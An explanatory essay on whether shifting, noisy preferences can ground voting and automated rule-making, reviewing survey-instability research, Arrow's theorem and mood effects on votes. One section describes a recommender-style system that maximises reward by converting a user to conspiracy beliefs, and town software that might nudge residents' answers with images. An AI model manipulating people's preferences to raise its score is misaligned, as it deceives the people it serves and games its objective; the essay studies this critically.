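# Are people's preferences stable enough to govern by? Shifting wants, voting and automated rule-making

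## What is the argument that people's wants are too unstable to govern by?

Preference-based government is guided by what people want. It has long used elections, referendums and opinion polls, and a newer tool is software that learns people's preferences or acts on them. Critics object that people often answer the same political or moral question differently on different days, so by Thursday they may have little reason to accept a decision based on Monday's answers. The objection matters both to political scientists who study voting and to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to.

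Suppose a town council lets software decide whether to ban through traffic from the centre. The software polls all 10,000 residents daily and enacts the majority's answer. On an ordinary day, 5,200 residents favour the ban and 4,800 oppose it, so the barriers go up. The next morning, 201 supporters change their answers because it is raining, or because the question mentions ambulances. Now 4,999 favour the ban and 5,001 oppose it, so the barriers come down. About 2 percent of the town has reopened the road for everybody, and the shops that moved their deliveries to the back entrance have to move them again.

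A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not the person has ever voiced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) similarly treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, so liking quiet streets becomes a preference only when a person ranks them against something else, such as a quicker drive. A stated preference is what a person says or votes for when asked, as distinct from the preference it is taken to show. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many individual preferences into one collective choice, such as the town's majority vote. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, shows that different procedures can pick different winners from identical ballots. The word "rule" on its own means a general, public requirement that applies to future cases and stays in force until changed, as the traffic ban is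 meant to. Automated governance is the use of software to make or apply such requirements, with people's preferences as input.

These systems include referendums, in which people vote on a question once and the result may stand for years, and standing polls like the town's, in which people answer repeatedly. They also include learned preference models, statistical models that predict people's choices in new cases from their past choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, trained such models on volunteers' decisions about which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Another such system is the AI delegate, a software agent built to vote, negotiate or deliberate for one person.

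Asking people often what they want reveals changes of mind that infrequent asking would miss. When a learned model predicts their preferences, these changes can go unnoticed for a long time, because the predictions don't show how old the training data is. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies two ways in which alignment methods assume that values stay the same. Developers may adopt one set of values or preferences as a permanent target, or a personalised assistant may treat its current estimate of a user's preferences as the target.

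### The five premises

The argument against governing by preferences can be set out like this:

1. The system's authority rests on doing what people want.
2. The system has access only to stated preferences.
3. Stated preferences vary with mood, wording and moment.
4. The variation is large enough to change collective outcomes.
5. Rules must hold still if people are to live by them.

Therefore, making rules out of people's preferences is unreliable.

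The political scientist Larry Bartels made the closest published statement of this argument in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* (2003), where he argued that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences". He accepted that people hold meaningful values and beliefs, but thought these were too incomplete and too loosely connected to settle what someone wants on a given policy. A question brings some of a person's attitudes to mind and not others, and a slightly different question brings up a different selection. Bartels relied mainly on the effects of wording and context. This makes his challenge harder to escape in one respect, because it would apply even if people's moods never changed.

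Each premise can be denied, and the denials lead to quite different places.

The first issue is authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy separates justifications that appeal to the results of democratic decision-making from those that appeal to values in the method itself. The first group includes responsiveness theories, which hold that democracy protects people's interests because it responds to their judgments or preferences. These theories need premise 1, or something close to it. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, defends a different ground: a person ought to obey a democratic law because everyone had an equal say in making it, and disobedience fails to respect that equality. If Viehoff is right, the town's ban could bind a resident even if the majority behind it was a fluke. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Democracy*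 lists carrying out the popular will alongside other grounds, including the fairness of majority rule, the social relationships that participation makes possible, and democracy's contribution to liberty or truth. These alternatives may not entirely avoid the problem of unstable preferences, though. A lottery with one ticket each would also treat everyone equally, but most people expect a vote to be connected to what the voters think.

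The claim that a system has access only to stated preferences would be false if it could learn what people want from their behaviour. The town, for instance, could count who drives through the centre and who walks. But *Aggregation* describes an "inversion problem" in inferring wants from behaviour, because behaviour can also misrepresent them. If someone takes crisps whenever they are there, a smart pantry would register a preference for crisps, even when the person would rather eat better and keeps giving in. Doctors' prescribing shifts over the day as they tire, so a system that learned from all their decisions equally would treat the effects of fatigue as medical judgment.

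A more radical reply is that nothing lies behind the choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice and dropping mental states from the theory, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have mostly not adopted this approach. His proposal removes the gap between preference and stated preference, but it doesn't help the town, because someone who answers differently on Tuesday would then have a different preference on Tuesday.

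Premise 3 would fail if people gave the same answer whenever and however they were asked, or if their answers changed only when the facts did. If a resident stops supporting the ban because a bridge has closed and the only way to the hospital is now through the centre, they have a good reason to change their answer. But there is plenty of evidence that people's answers also vary without such a reason. In the kidney study, participants changed their answer to an identical case about 6 to 20 percent of the time, on average, within two weeks.

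Whether that variation changes collective outcomes depends heavily on the margin. With 52 percent support, a net shift of 201 people reverses the town's decision; with 70 percent support, it would take 2,001. Switches in opposite directions also offset each other, so the total can stay the same even when many people change their minds. Premise 4 is therefore true of only some questions, and showing that individuals waver is not enough to settle it in general.

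Wording seems to have decided the outcome of at least one real vote. In 1997 Houston's city council reworded a proposed referendum that would have asked residents about banning discrimination and "preferential treatment". The new version asked directly about banning affirmative action in city contracting and hiring. Bartels quotes a newspaper report that the legal effect was the same either way. Residents rejected the ban by 55 percent to 45, though polls had indicated that they would approve the original version. The original version never went to a vote, so the comparison rests on those polls.

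*Federalist 62*, one of the essays from 1787–88 defending the proposed US Constitution, supports the premise that rules must hold still. It asks of constantly changing law, "how can that be a rule, which is little known, and less fixed?" The legal philosopher Lon Fuller likewise counted constancy through time among the requirements of law, as *The Impersonal Rule of Law* (2015) recounts. The premise looks strong for a traffic ban, which people plan around, but weak for decisions that nobody plans around. If the software chose the music in the town square, for example, a daily reversal would do no harm. Even for the traffic ban, the premise only rules out tying the rule to the latest answer, so the town could still poll every day and change the ban once a year.

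### Four kinds of instability

In this argument, the single term "variation" covers at least four different things, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

Noise is short-lived variation in answers around a view that has not itself changed. For example, a resident who has wanted the ban for years might press "no" after sleeping badly and skimming the question. Keswani and colleagues count lapses of attention and fatigue as noise and hold that they should not affect what a system learns. Bodily states can have a similar effect even when people answer carefully. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which hunger and arousal altered how impatient people were and how they judged risks. It would be sensible for the town to ask several times and act on the average, since following a stray answer would not help anyone, including the person who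 gave it.

Averaging answers over time does not remove the effect of a question's wording. Suppose the software asks every day whether to "ban drivers from the centre", and that a question about "keeping the centre free of through traffic" would draw ten points more support. The town could then collect a year of steady results that were all skewed in the same direction. Bartels reports a similar pattern in American surveys from 1984, 1985 and 1986. Each year, 20 to 25 percent of respondents said the country was spending too little on "welfare", while 63 to 65 percent said it was spending too little on "assistance to the poor". The results for each wording hardly changed over the three years, even though switching from one wording to the other turned a minority into a large majority.

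The town needs to decide publicly on the wording here, perhaps using several versions at once, and that is difficult. In a 1950 experiment, 36 percent of Americans would admit communist newspaper reporters to the country, but 73 percent would do so after first considering whether Russia should admit American reporters. Bartels suspects that most observers would trust the second result more, because it includes a consideration that citizens find relevant once somebody raises it. But there are always more considerations to raise, and no agreed point at which to stop.

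Raising extra considerations can also lower support for things people say they cherish. Northwestern University (2026) describes a study in which Nisbet and Mortenson asked some 600 US residents to weigh democratic principles against economic security, rather than asking in the abstract whether they supported democracy. Support fell substantially when the choice involved economic hardship. Other pairs of wordings produce different answers even though neither wording adds a consideration. In the mid-1970s, between 44 and 48 percent of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it. Bartels saw no sensible way to say which figure was the true one.

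Lasting preference change differs from noise because the new answer is the right one to record. For example, a resident who has a child and starts walking to school through the centre may want the traffic gone from then on. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that people's priorities shift across the life span and that values differ between generations. Some apparent changes occur only because people learn what would give them what they already wanted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes these from genuine changes of value, which may come about through drift, a person's own will, or a transforming experience. A town that averaged its polls over ten years to remove noise would be governing the new parent partly by wishes they no longer hold. It ought to follow such changes, at some speed. But a single switched answer looks the same in the data whether it came from fatigue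 or a real change in preference, and Keswani and colleagues stress that choices alone are a poor guide to how and why people changed their minds.

The last kind is induced change, in which a system or government changes people's preferences and then acts on the new ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* how this can happen without anyone intending it. The usual mathematical model of a decision-making system has one reward function, which scores each action. They instead used a separate reward function for each state of mind the person might be in, and let the system's actions move the person from one state to another.

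In their simplest example, a user named Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first time the system shows him one, he scores it at −100, but it also converts him, and he scores each later showing at +100. The total is back to zero after two steps and reaches +100 after three, so a system that maximises the running total over more than two steps will convert Bob. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes that incentive, but if he starts out as a believer, the system then does best by reinforcing his belief indefinitely.

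The town's software would have the same incentive if its designers rewarded it for the share of residents content with the rule in force. It might send out a photograph of children playing in an empty street just before the daily question, if that raised contentment more easily than any change to the traffic. Opinion can also shift in a gentler way, as when the ban takes effect, people get used to the quiet, and within a year 60 percent support it. Kanwal and Tran cite many experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Few would call this second case manipulation, although the government produced the preference it now follows. More polling cannot distinguish the two cases, because the system has already changed people's answers. Somebody has to examine how the change came about and set limits on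 what the software may do to influence opinion.

### Plato's democratic man

The worry is far older than opinion research. In the *Republic*, Plato describes the kind of person who corresponds to a democratic city. This man lives "day by day indulging the appetite of the day". He drinks to the sound of the flute, then takes only water and diets. He exercises for a while, then idles, then seems busy with philosophy. Often he takes up politics, where he "says and does whatever enters his head". Democracies in Plato's account mostly fill their offices by lot, and the man governs himself the same way, giving control to whichever desire comes along until that desire is satisfied.

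Johnstone (2013) argues that desires of every kind rule Plato's democratic man in turn, whereas the common reading is that bodily appetite rules him. That makes him much more like an ordinary voter, who cares about public causes as well as bodily pleasures. He means each desire while it lasts, so the changes in what he wants are not measurement error. Plato's complaint is that he refuses to rank his desires, insisting that all pleasures are alike and deserve equal esteem, so his life has no order, and better polling would not supply one. The five-premise argument does not depend on Plato's contempt for him. Its proponents can grant that every resident's wish deserves satisfaction and still doubt that there is one steady wish to satisfy. Plato also draws a parallel between the city and the man, which assumes without proof that a city of changeable people will itself be changeable.

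### Arrow's theorem and the rankings it starts from

People who doubt that there is any such thing as the will of the people often cite a result that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow asked which procedures could turn individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting some modest-looking conditions. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five:

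- The procedure must cope with any combination of individual rankings.
- It must always produce a ranking, with ties allowed but no going round in circles.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so must the group.
- There must be no single person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two.

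Arrow proved that with more than two options no procedure satisfies all five.

Suppose the town adds a third option, a charge for driving through. A third of residents rank the ban first, the charge second and the open road last. Another third rank them charge, open road, ban, and the rest rank them open road, ban, charge. Two thirds then prefer the ban to the charge, two thirds prefer the charge to the open road, and two thirds prefer the open road to the ban, so each option loses a majority vote to another. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude from Arrow's result that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

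The circle and people's changing wants are independent problems. Nobody in that example has changed their mind, and the circle would remain even if each resident kept the same ranking for life, because the theorem takes one complete and consistent ranking per person as its input. Arrow's result does not apply to the original yes-or-no question, which has only two options, yet the daily poll on it still flips.

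Arrow did require procedures to handle many different sets of rankings, but these represented preferences people might turn out to have, not changes in the same people's preferences from day to day. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes change, we may expect a new collective ordering, and nothing requires it to resemble the old one. This is a reasonable point about the theory of collective choice, but it also roughly describes the problem for residents who have to know whether the road will be open tomorrow. Before any aggregation rule can run, someone must decide which day's rankings to use and what wording to use when collecting them, and Arrow's conditions do not specify either.

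## How often do people change their political answers, and why?

When researchers ask the same people the same yes-or-no political question twice, about a quarter switch their answer, even if nothing relevant has happened in between. Response instability is the share of people who switch. According to *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026), survey researchers have known about it for at least 75 years and still disagree about the cause.

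The reason residents change their answers matters to the town with the daily traffic poll. If they have no opinion about traffic, more polling won't reveal one. If they have a steady opinion that a clumsy question obscures, the town should rewrite the question. If they see good reasons on both sides and answer according to whichever comes to mind, each answer is sincere but incomplete.

### No opinion, a bad question or mixed feelings

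In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that some of the public hold firm views on public policy, while a large remainder answer survey questions more or less at random. His evidence came from panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once. Many people's answers changed so much between interviews that they seemed to have no opinion at all. Converse called these answers "nonattitudes".

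Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that ambiguous questions could produce the same pattern among people whose views never changed. For example, someone whose opinion lies between points 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale may choose 4 one year and 5 the next. When Achen corrected statistically for measurement error, most of the instability disappeared. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder reached a similar conclusion in 2008 with a simpler method. They averaged each person's answers to many questions on one broad subject so that the errors in single questions would partly cancel. The averages were much steadier than the separate answers.

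John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) thought the variation came from the person. They proposed that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones are on their minds at the time, so a changed answer does not show that someone has no thoughts about it. A resident might support the traffic ban on Monday, when she is thinking about the noise outside the school, and oppose it on Thursday, when she is thinking about driving her mother to the hospital. Bartels's claim that citizens have attitudes without having preferences rests on a similar view.

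These accounts are hard to choose between because they predict much the same survey results. Steady averages do not show which is right, because averaging reduces every kind of randomness, whether it comes from the resident's mixed feelings about traffic or from a badly worded question.

### What people know about the parties

In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) tried to work out whether people's answers change because their opinions are unstable or because the survey questions are bad. Bad questions should make everybody's answers about equally unstable, since everybody answers the same ones, while unstable opinions should make answers change more among people who know less about politics. Earlier tests of this used quizzes on general political knowledge and had mixed results. Freeder and colleagues suspected that the quizzes measured the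 wrong knowledge. They thought that opinions become stable when people learn which positions belong together on the left and which on the right, which Converse had called knowing "what goes with what".

They therefore looked for panels that asked people to place the parties or candidates on the same policy scales as themselves. A respondent passed on an issue if they placed the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews. Requiring the correct order twice reduced lucky guesses. The data came from American panels between 1972 and 1996, British panels between 1992 and 2001, and a survey the researchers ran in 2015 and 2016.

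The 1972–76 American panel included four economic questions, about taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. Freeder and colleagues combined each person's four answers into a score and correlated the 1972 scores with the 1976 scores. A correlation of 1 would mean people kept their relative positions exactly, and 0 would mean the earlier scores did not help predict the later ones. The correlation was 0.88 among respondents who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none. General political knowledge made far less difference, with correlations of 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth of the sample and 0.67 in the most knowledgeable.

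The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew where the parties stood on it. The researchers compared each respondent's answers across issues to check whether knowledge and stability went together only because some people fill in surveys more carefully. On most issues, knowing the parties' positions went with stability only among people who agreed with their own party. The views of people who knew their party's position and disagreed with it fluctuated a great deal, a difference that careful form-filling would not produce. The exceptions included abortion, marijuana and busing to desegregate schools, where even people who disagreed with their party kept stable views.

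From these results, Freeder and colleagues estimated that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They first counted people whose level of party knowledge was associated with a correlation of roughly 0.7 or more, which gave 25 to 50 percent. They then lowered the range because only 70 to 80 percent of people who know the parties' positions on an issue agree with their own party about it.

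This estimate depends on where one draws the line for "stable". The interviews were also often years apart, so some of the movement must be lasting preference change. Still, the contrast between 0.88 and 0.36 is too large for bad questions alone to explain. Freeder and colleagues leave open whether people choose a party that shares their views or take their views from the party, though they think the pattern fits the second explanation best. To the extent that people copy their party, a poll with steady results may be measuring the party's programme, which is awkward for defenders of preference-based government as well.

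### Asking again a few minutes later

Asking people the same question twice accurately measures how unstable their answers are only if nothing relevant changes in between, respondents do not remember their first answer, and those who drop out do not differ in stability from those who stay. The first two conditions conflict, because a longer gap gives people more time to forget but also allows more time for circumstances to change.

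Jenke and King got around this with conjoint questions, which ask respondents to choose between two options, often invented candidates, each with a list of attributes. Because conjoint questions look much alike, a survey can ask one, follow it with three others, and then repeat the first without people noticing. Katherine Clayton and colleagues had earlier used the technique with 9,472 respondents, none of whom mentioned seeing a question twice.

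Over three years, Jenke and King measured instability this way in 53 surveys. On average, 23.0 percent of respondents changed their answer within a single sitting. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, the figure would have been 50 percent.

Jenke and King compared this with the earliest panel survey with good enough records, a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York, which asked people about their vote choice in two interviews a month apart. Some people dropped out between interviews, so Jenke and King calculated the lowest and highest possible figures, which were 11 and 33 percent, with a midpoint of 22 percent. The match is loose, because the range is wide and people can really change their minds in a month. But there is no sign that decades of improvement in survey design have made people's answers more consistent.

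Better wording might not make people's answers more stable. Adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion may well make people more opposed to it, but it would do so both times they answered, so the number who switched need not change. Jenke and King tested this by repairing four questions from a major American election survey, for instance by adding missing labels to the answers and rewriting a question that asked about two things at once. They then randomly assigned people to the old or new versions. Instability rose slightly on two questions and fell slightly on the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They could raise instability with bad wording, but they needed a question as confusing as "Which candidate do you not dislike the most?"

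The town could therefore find a fair wording for its traffic question and still see about as many residents switch from day to day.

Jenke and King also tested Zaller and Feldman's idea. If people switch because different considerations come to mind, then giving them the same prompt each time before they answer should make their answers more alike. Jenke and King tried five prompts, including ones about candidates' age, race and gender, and found almost no effect. This is limited evidence against Zaller and Feldman, because a single prompt can't control everything on a person's mind. Jenke and King accept that sampling from considerations may be one way randomness enters an answer.

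### Random choices between known odds

Their own explanation is that people are somewhat random by nature. Memory, attention and the act of choosing vary from moment to moment, so answers would vary even if the questions were perfect and people knew what they wanted. This is a source of noise, in the sense used in the previous section.

To test it, Jenke and King removed respondents' uncertainty about the odds. They told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and that Candidate B had a one in four chance. Respondents knew nothing else about the candidates and chose between them for four separate offices. Anyone trying to get the best result should choose A all four times, because A is the better bet each time. On average, 45 percent of respondents chose B at least once.

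The researchers repeated the experiment with B as the favourite, with different odds, and with ten votes to divide between the candidates in a single election. In some versions, they first quizzed people on the instructions and corrected their mistakes. Across eight surveys, 45 to 66 percent of respondents chose with some randomness, with an average of 50.5 percent.

Many of them may have been probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it is likely to be the better one. Psychologists have found this habit in thousands of people, and in other animals including pigeons and bees. People who do this are right less often than they could be. If A is better with 70 percent probability, someone who always picks A will be right 70 percent of the time, while someone who picks A in only 70 percent of cases will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time.

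These experiments make it hard to blame all inconsistency on people not knowing what is good for them. They are weaker evidence about where the 23 percent comes from. Dividing several votes at one sitting is not the same as giving two different answers to one question, and some respondents may have spread their votes deliberately, as investors spread their money. The candidates also had no policies, parties or records, so respondents were choosing between probabilities, which a voter who cares strongly about abortion does not usually do.

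### Hurry, worry and wandering thoughts

Some of the randomness depends on how much time people have to answer. When Jenke and King randomly assigned time limits for each conjoint question, people given two seconds switched their answers about half the time, as often as if they had chosen at random. With six seconds, the rate was 26 percent. In a separate analysis of people who took as long as they liked, instability stopped falling at around ten seconds and stayed at 22 percent for longer times.

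People's minds also wander while they answer. Asked right after a question, 26.3 percent of respondents said unrelated thoughts had crossed their minds, and they were 10 percentage points more likely to switch answers than those who reported no such thoughts. The content of the thoughts seems to have mattered little, since the researchers read people's descriptions of them and judged that at most 5 percent could have influenced the answer. Wandering thoughts probably affect answers mainly by taking time away from the question.

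Just before the survey, about a third of respondents had been very or fairly preoccupied with worries about money, health, family or similar matters. Of those with no such worries, 21 percent switched answers, and the rate was 13 points higher among the very preoccupied. It was 11 points lower in the oldest group than in the youngest. Jenke and King could not assign people to be worried, and their attempts to manipulate mind-wandering failed, so these are associations and may have other causes.

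Jenke and King advise survey researchers to measure preoccupation and consider leaving out respondents who are too distracted to answer properly, though they admit that the results would then describe only the people who remain. A government can't exclude distracted voters in this way. People in poverty are often preoccupied with money, as Jenke and King point out, so such a filter would take votes away from residents because they have troubles. The town would do better to ask a short question in plain words and give people time to answer it. But even the unworried respondents switched their answers 21 percent of the time, so calmer conditions would remove only part of the noise.

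### What 23 percent implies about one person

A little algebra shows why 23 percent instability does not mean that 23 percent of people have changed their minds.

Suppose a person gives their usual answer with probability p each time, and that the two occasions are independent. They can switch in two ways. They may give the usual answer first and the other one second, which has probability p(1 − p), or do the reverse, which has the same probability. The chance of a switch is therefore:

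2p(1 − p)

This equals zero if p is 1 and has a maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5. Setting it equal to 0.23 gives p ≈ 0.87. If everyone had the same p, each person would give their usual answer 87 percent of the time, and nobody would need to have changed their mind.

With that value of p, a town that asked a resident five times and took the majority answer would get the resident's usual answer 98 percent of the time, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to govern by preferences.

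But p may differ from person to person. Suppose 54 percent of residents always give the same answer and the other 46 percent toss a coin every time. Half of the coin-tossers would switch, so instability would again be 23 percent. This second town is close to what Converse described. Nearly half of its residents have no usual answer, so asking them repeatedly would not reveal one.

Telling these towns apart takes more than two answers per person. If the software asked ten times, about 24 percent of residents in the first town would give the same answer every time, compared with 54 percent in the second. Real populations probably fall in between. The correlations Freeder and colleagues found suggest that p differs a lot between people, and for the same person from one issue to another.

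For this reason, we shouldn't treat 0.87 as a fact about people. It is also the highest average that fits the data, because if p varies and the 23 percent stays the same, the average is lower. In the second town, for example, people give what could count as their usual answer only 77 percent of the time.

### Do invented candidates tell us about real issues?

Most of the 53 surveys asked people to choose between options they had never seen before, and the choice had no consequences. Jenke and King note that people are especially likely to choose inconsistently when the stakes are low, as they are in surveys. Answers would probably be more stable on a subject people have thought about for years.

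Their own comparison of eleven questions supports this. Instability was close to zero for a question about gender, about 26 percent for the standard conjoint question, and 53 percent for a long question about environmental regulation, which asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale. The scale inflates that last figure, since moving from 4 to 5 counts as a different answer. But in general, questions that took longer to read and understand had less stable answers.

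Familiar issues with two possible answers allow a fairer comparison. The General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults, asked the same people over several years whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) reports that 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews, roughly two years apart. That is 11 percent, about half the rate at which people reversed themselves on invented candidates within a few minutes. Even if all of those changes were noise, the formula gives p ≈ 0.94.

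The 23 percent figure is therefore probably too high for familiar moral questions. It may be about right for a referendum on an unfamiliar technical measure, although voters usually have weeks to think and hear arguments. The town's daily poll could be the worst case. Residents know their own streets, but the timing experiment suggests that if they answer in two seconds between other messages, many of their answers will be close to random.

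### Answers that wobble around a settled view

Surveys that follow the same people for many years mostly contradict the idea that political answers keep drifting and never return. If they did, small daily changes would add up, and a ten-year-old answer would be of very little use.

In *The Stability of Immigration Attitudes*, Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020) found that three quarters of the 97 articles they reviewed had assumed that views on immigration are flexible. They analysed nine panels from the United States and western Europe, covering periods when one might expect big changes, including the 2008 recession, the European refugee crisis and the Brexit referendum.

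In the Dutch panel, 58 percent of people gave the same answer on a five-point scale in 2009 as in 2008. Kustov and colleagues reasoned that if 42 percent really changed their views each year, only 0.58⁹, or 0.7 percent, should still have been giving their 2008 answer in 2017, but 50 percent were. That benchmark is too low, because some people who had changed their answer would return to it by chance, and even random answers on a five-point scale would match about a fifth of the time. The small decline is more telling, because the share whose answer differed from 2008 was already 42 percent after one year and only 50 percent after nine.

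Averages of several questions were even more stable. Dutch respondents' answers in 2008 and 2017 correlated at about 0.51 for single questions and 0.72 for a combined score of six questions. In Britain, combined scores from 2014 and 2017, before and after the Brexit referendum, correlated at 0.81. When events did move people's views, the effects were small and soon faded. Kustov and colleagues suggest that a crisis may make voters care more about immigration without changing which side they are on. This greater concern could still change an election result.

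Kiley and Vaisey looked at 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014. Each person gave three interviews over four years. The researchers wanted to know whether changes last, which they called active updating, or whether people depart briefly from a baseline and return to it, which they called settled dispositions. These possibilities make different predictions about the third interview. If changes last, the second answer should be a better guide to the third than the first answer is. If people fluctuate around a baseline, the first and second answers should be equally good guides. Their model can be written as:

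predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the later one. The weight φ is 0.5 if people's answers only fluctuate, and rises towards 1 as more of the changes last.

For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40 percent of the questions showed no evidence of lasting change. On the abortion question, 257 people changed their answer. If they had only been fluctuating, about half of them, or 129, should have kept the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18, less than 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. One could argue for 37, by assuming that everyone who had really changed kept the new answer and the rest split evenly, but that is still under 2 percent.

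For most questions in the survey, a person's answer from four years ago predicted their current answer about as well as their answer from two years ago did. So a person can change their answer several times without changing their view.

Some views did change for good. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed active updating, at a time when Democratic leaders, and some Republican ones, were declaring their support for gay marriage. Confidence in the executive branch shifted when a new president took office, though people were then judging a different administration. Several other views were still forming in people under 30 but had settled in older people. The country also became more favourable to legalising marijuana, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute this mainly to younger people replacing older ones, so a society's opinion can change even when few adults change theirs.

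Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same questions with a method that made fuller use of all three answers. They analysed each question separately in each of three panels, which gave 536 cases. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71 percent of them and the active-updating model in 16 percent, with the rest unclear. Active updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading newspapers, owning a gun and going to bars. These are habits and possessions, which tend to last once acquired.

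People's views on abortion are especially stable. PoliSciData's *Abortion Attitudes Are Coherent, Enduring, and Predict Voter Shifts* summarises a 2025 study in which Natalie Hernandez and colleagues used a panel dataset of 130,000. People's views on abortion policy were more stable than standard measures of their personality. Views recorded before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade also predicted how people's intended votes would shift between 2020 and 2024. That would be very unlikely if these views were nonattitudes, or if people had merely copied them from the party they already supported.

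These findings do not refute Converse, however. "Settled", as Vaisey and Kiley use the word, means only that changes do not last. Someone who tosses a coin at every interview also makes no lasting changes, and so would fit the settled-dispositions model. To find out whether people have a view to return to, researchers have to look at how consistent their answers are, and this differs by subject. Kiley and Vaisey found that people gave consistent answers about abortion and marijuana but much less consistent ones about how much the government should spend on particular things. That fits what Freeder and colleagues found on economic policy, where many people did not know which party held which position.

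Part of the disagreement may also come from asking whether people change but not how much. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* makes this argument using 609 questions from seven surveys across five countries. Lasting personal change was common in these surveys but generally small, and in the United States it was less common among college graduates.

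Long panels can also miss some kinds of change. The model in Kiley and Vaisey compares people with one another, so if an event pushed everybody's answers the same way by the same amount, the shift would change the constant α but not φ. The follow-up checked for changes in the average answer and, for most questions, found little or none over four years. But because the interviews were about two years apart, neither study could detect a national mood that lasted only a week. If an election fell in that week, its result would stand for years after the mood had passed.

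## Do moods and chance events move votes?

A mood that spread through a country in election week would be a common shock, meaning something that pushes many people's answers the same way at once. Critics of democracy often cite several well-known studies that seem to show voters rewarding or punishing politicians after football games, droughts and shark attacks. These studies bear on three claims. There is moderate evidence that moods change the opinions people report, weak evidence that they change how people vote, and almost no evidence that they decide who wins.

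### Reading a mood as information

Psychologists usually explain this by saying that people who have to judge something check how they feel and assume that the thing caused the feeling. Suppose a resident gets soaked on her way home and then answers the town's question about the traffic ban. She notices that she feels gloomy and concludes that the ban isn't working. This would be sensible if the ban had made her gloomy, but her gloom came from the rain. Her mood pushes her answer in a particular direction, whereas the wandering thoughts in Jenke and King's surveys seemed mostly to take up time.

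In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested whether people mistake a passing mood for how they feel about something else. People rated their lives as less satisfying on rainy days than on sunny ones, but the difference disappeared when the researchers subtly linked people's feelings to the weather before asking. Presumably people then discounted their mood. Healy, Malhotra and Mo, in *Do Irrelevant Events Affect Voters' Decisions?*, describe this mistake as one of two ways a mood might affect voting. The other is that happy people more easily remember good things about a politician.

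The weather result has not held up well. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reports that Lucas and Lawless found no effect of weather on life satisfaction among about a million Americans. The blog also doubts that Schwarz and Clore found an effect because they chose unusual days, including the first sunny days of spring. People were not especially happy on those sunny days, but they were unhappy on the rainy ones, which came several days into a wet spell and so were much like the days before them. Barrington-Leigh (2008) did find that life satisfaction varied with recent cloud cover, though the effect was smaller than the original one.

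Weather may be a poor way to test the theory. MinnPost (2009) describes a German study in which 1,233 people filled in daily questionnaires about their emotions, and the weather explained very little of the variation in their mood. If rain hardly changes how people feel, studying it can't show much about how feelings affect their judgements. Small pieces of luck seem to have had more effect. *Weather Matters; Climate Doesn't* cites experiments from 1987 in which people reported greater well-being after finding a dime on a photocopier or receiving a chocolate bar. Schwarz worked on both experiments, so they are not an independent check.

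The best-known evidence on political opinions comes from basketball. During the 2009 American college tournament, Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010), in *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance*, surveyed 3,064 people who lived near colleges that had reached the last sixteen. People were more likely to approve of President Obama when their team had done better than the betting market expected. The effect shrank when the researchers made people more aware of the reasons for their state of mind, as the mood-as-information theory predicts.

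Ethan Busby, James Druckman and Alexandria Fredendall (2017) found that the result of a college football championship also affected students' approval of the president. When Busby and Druckman repeated the experiment in 2018, the game affected only some of the opinions they measured. They concluded that researchers needed to find out when such effects occur.

Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, tested whether sports results affect political opinions in Ireland, where Gaelic football and hurling are very popular and teams represent whole counties. National election surveys were running during 135 championship matches in 2002 and 2007, so the researchers could compare people interviewed shortly before and shortly after their county played. The match results made no difference to what people thought of the prime minister or their preferred party.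 Müller and Kneafsey suggest that Irish voters may know their politicians too well to rely on mood, or may be so used to big matches that they recognise how a defeat affects them. Either explanation could be right, but nobody proposed them before seeing the study's result.

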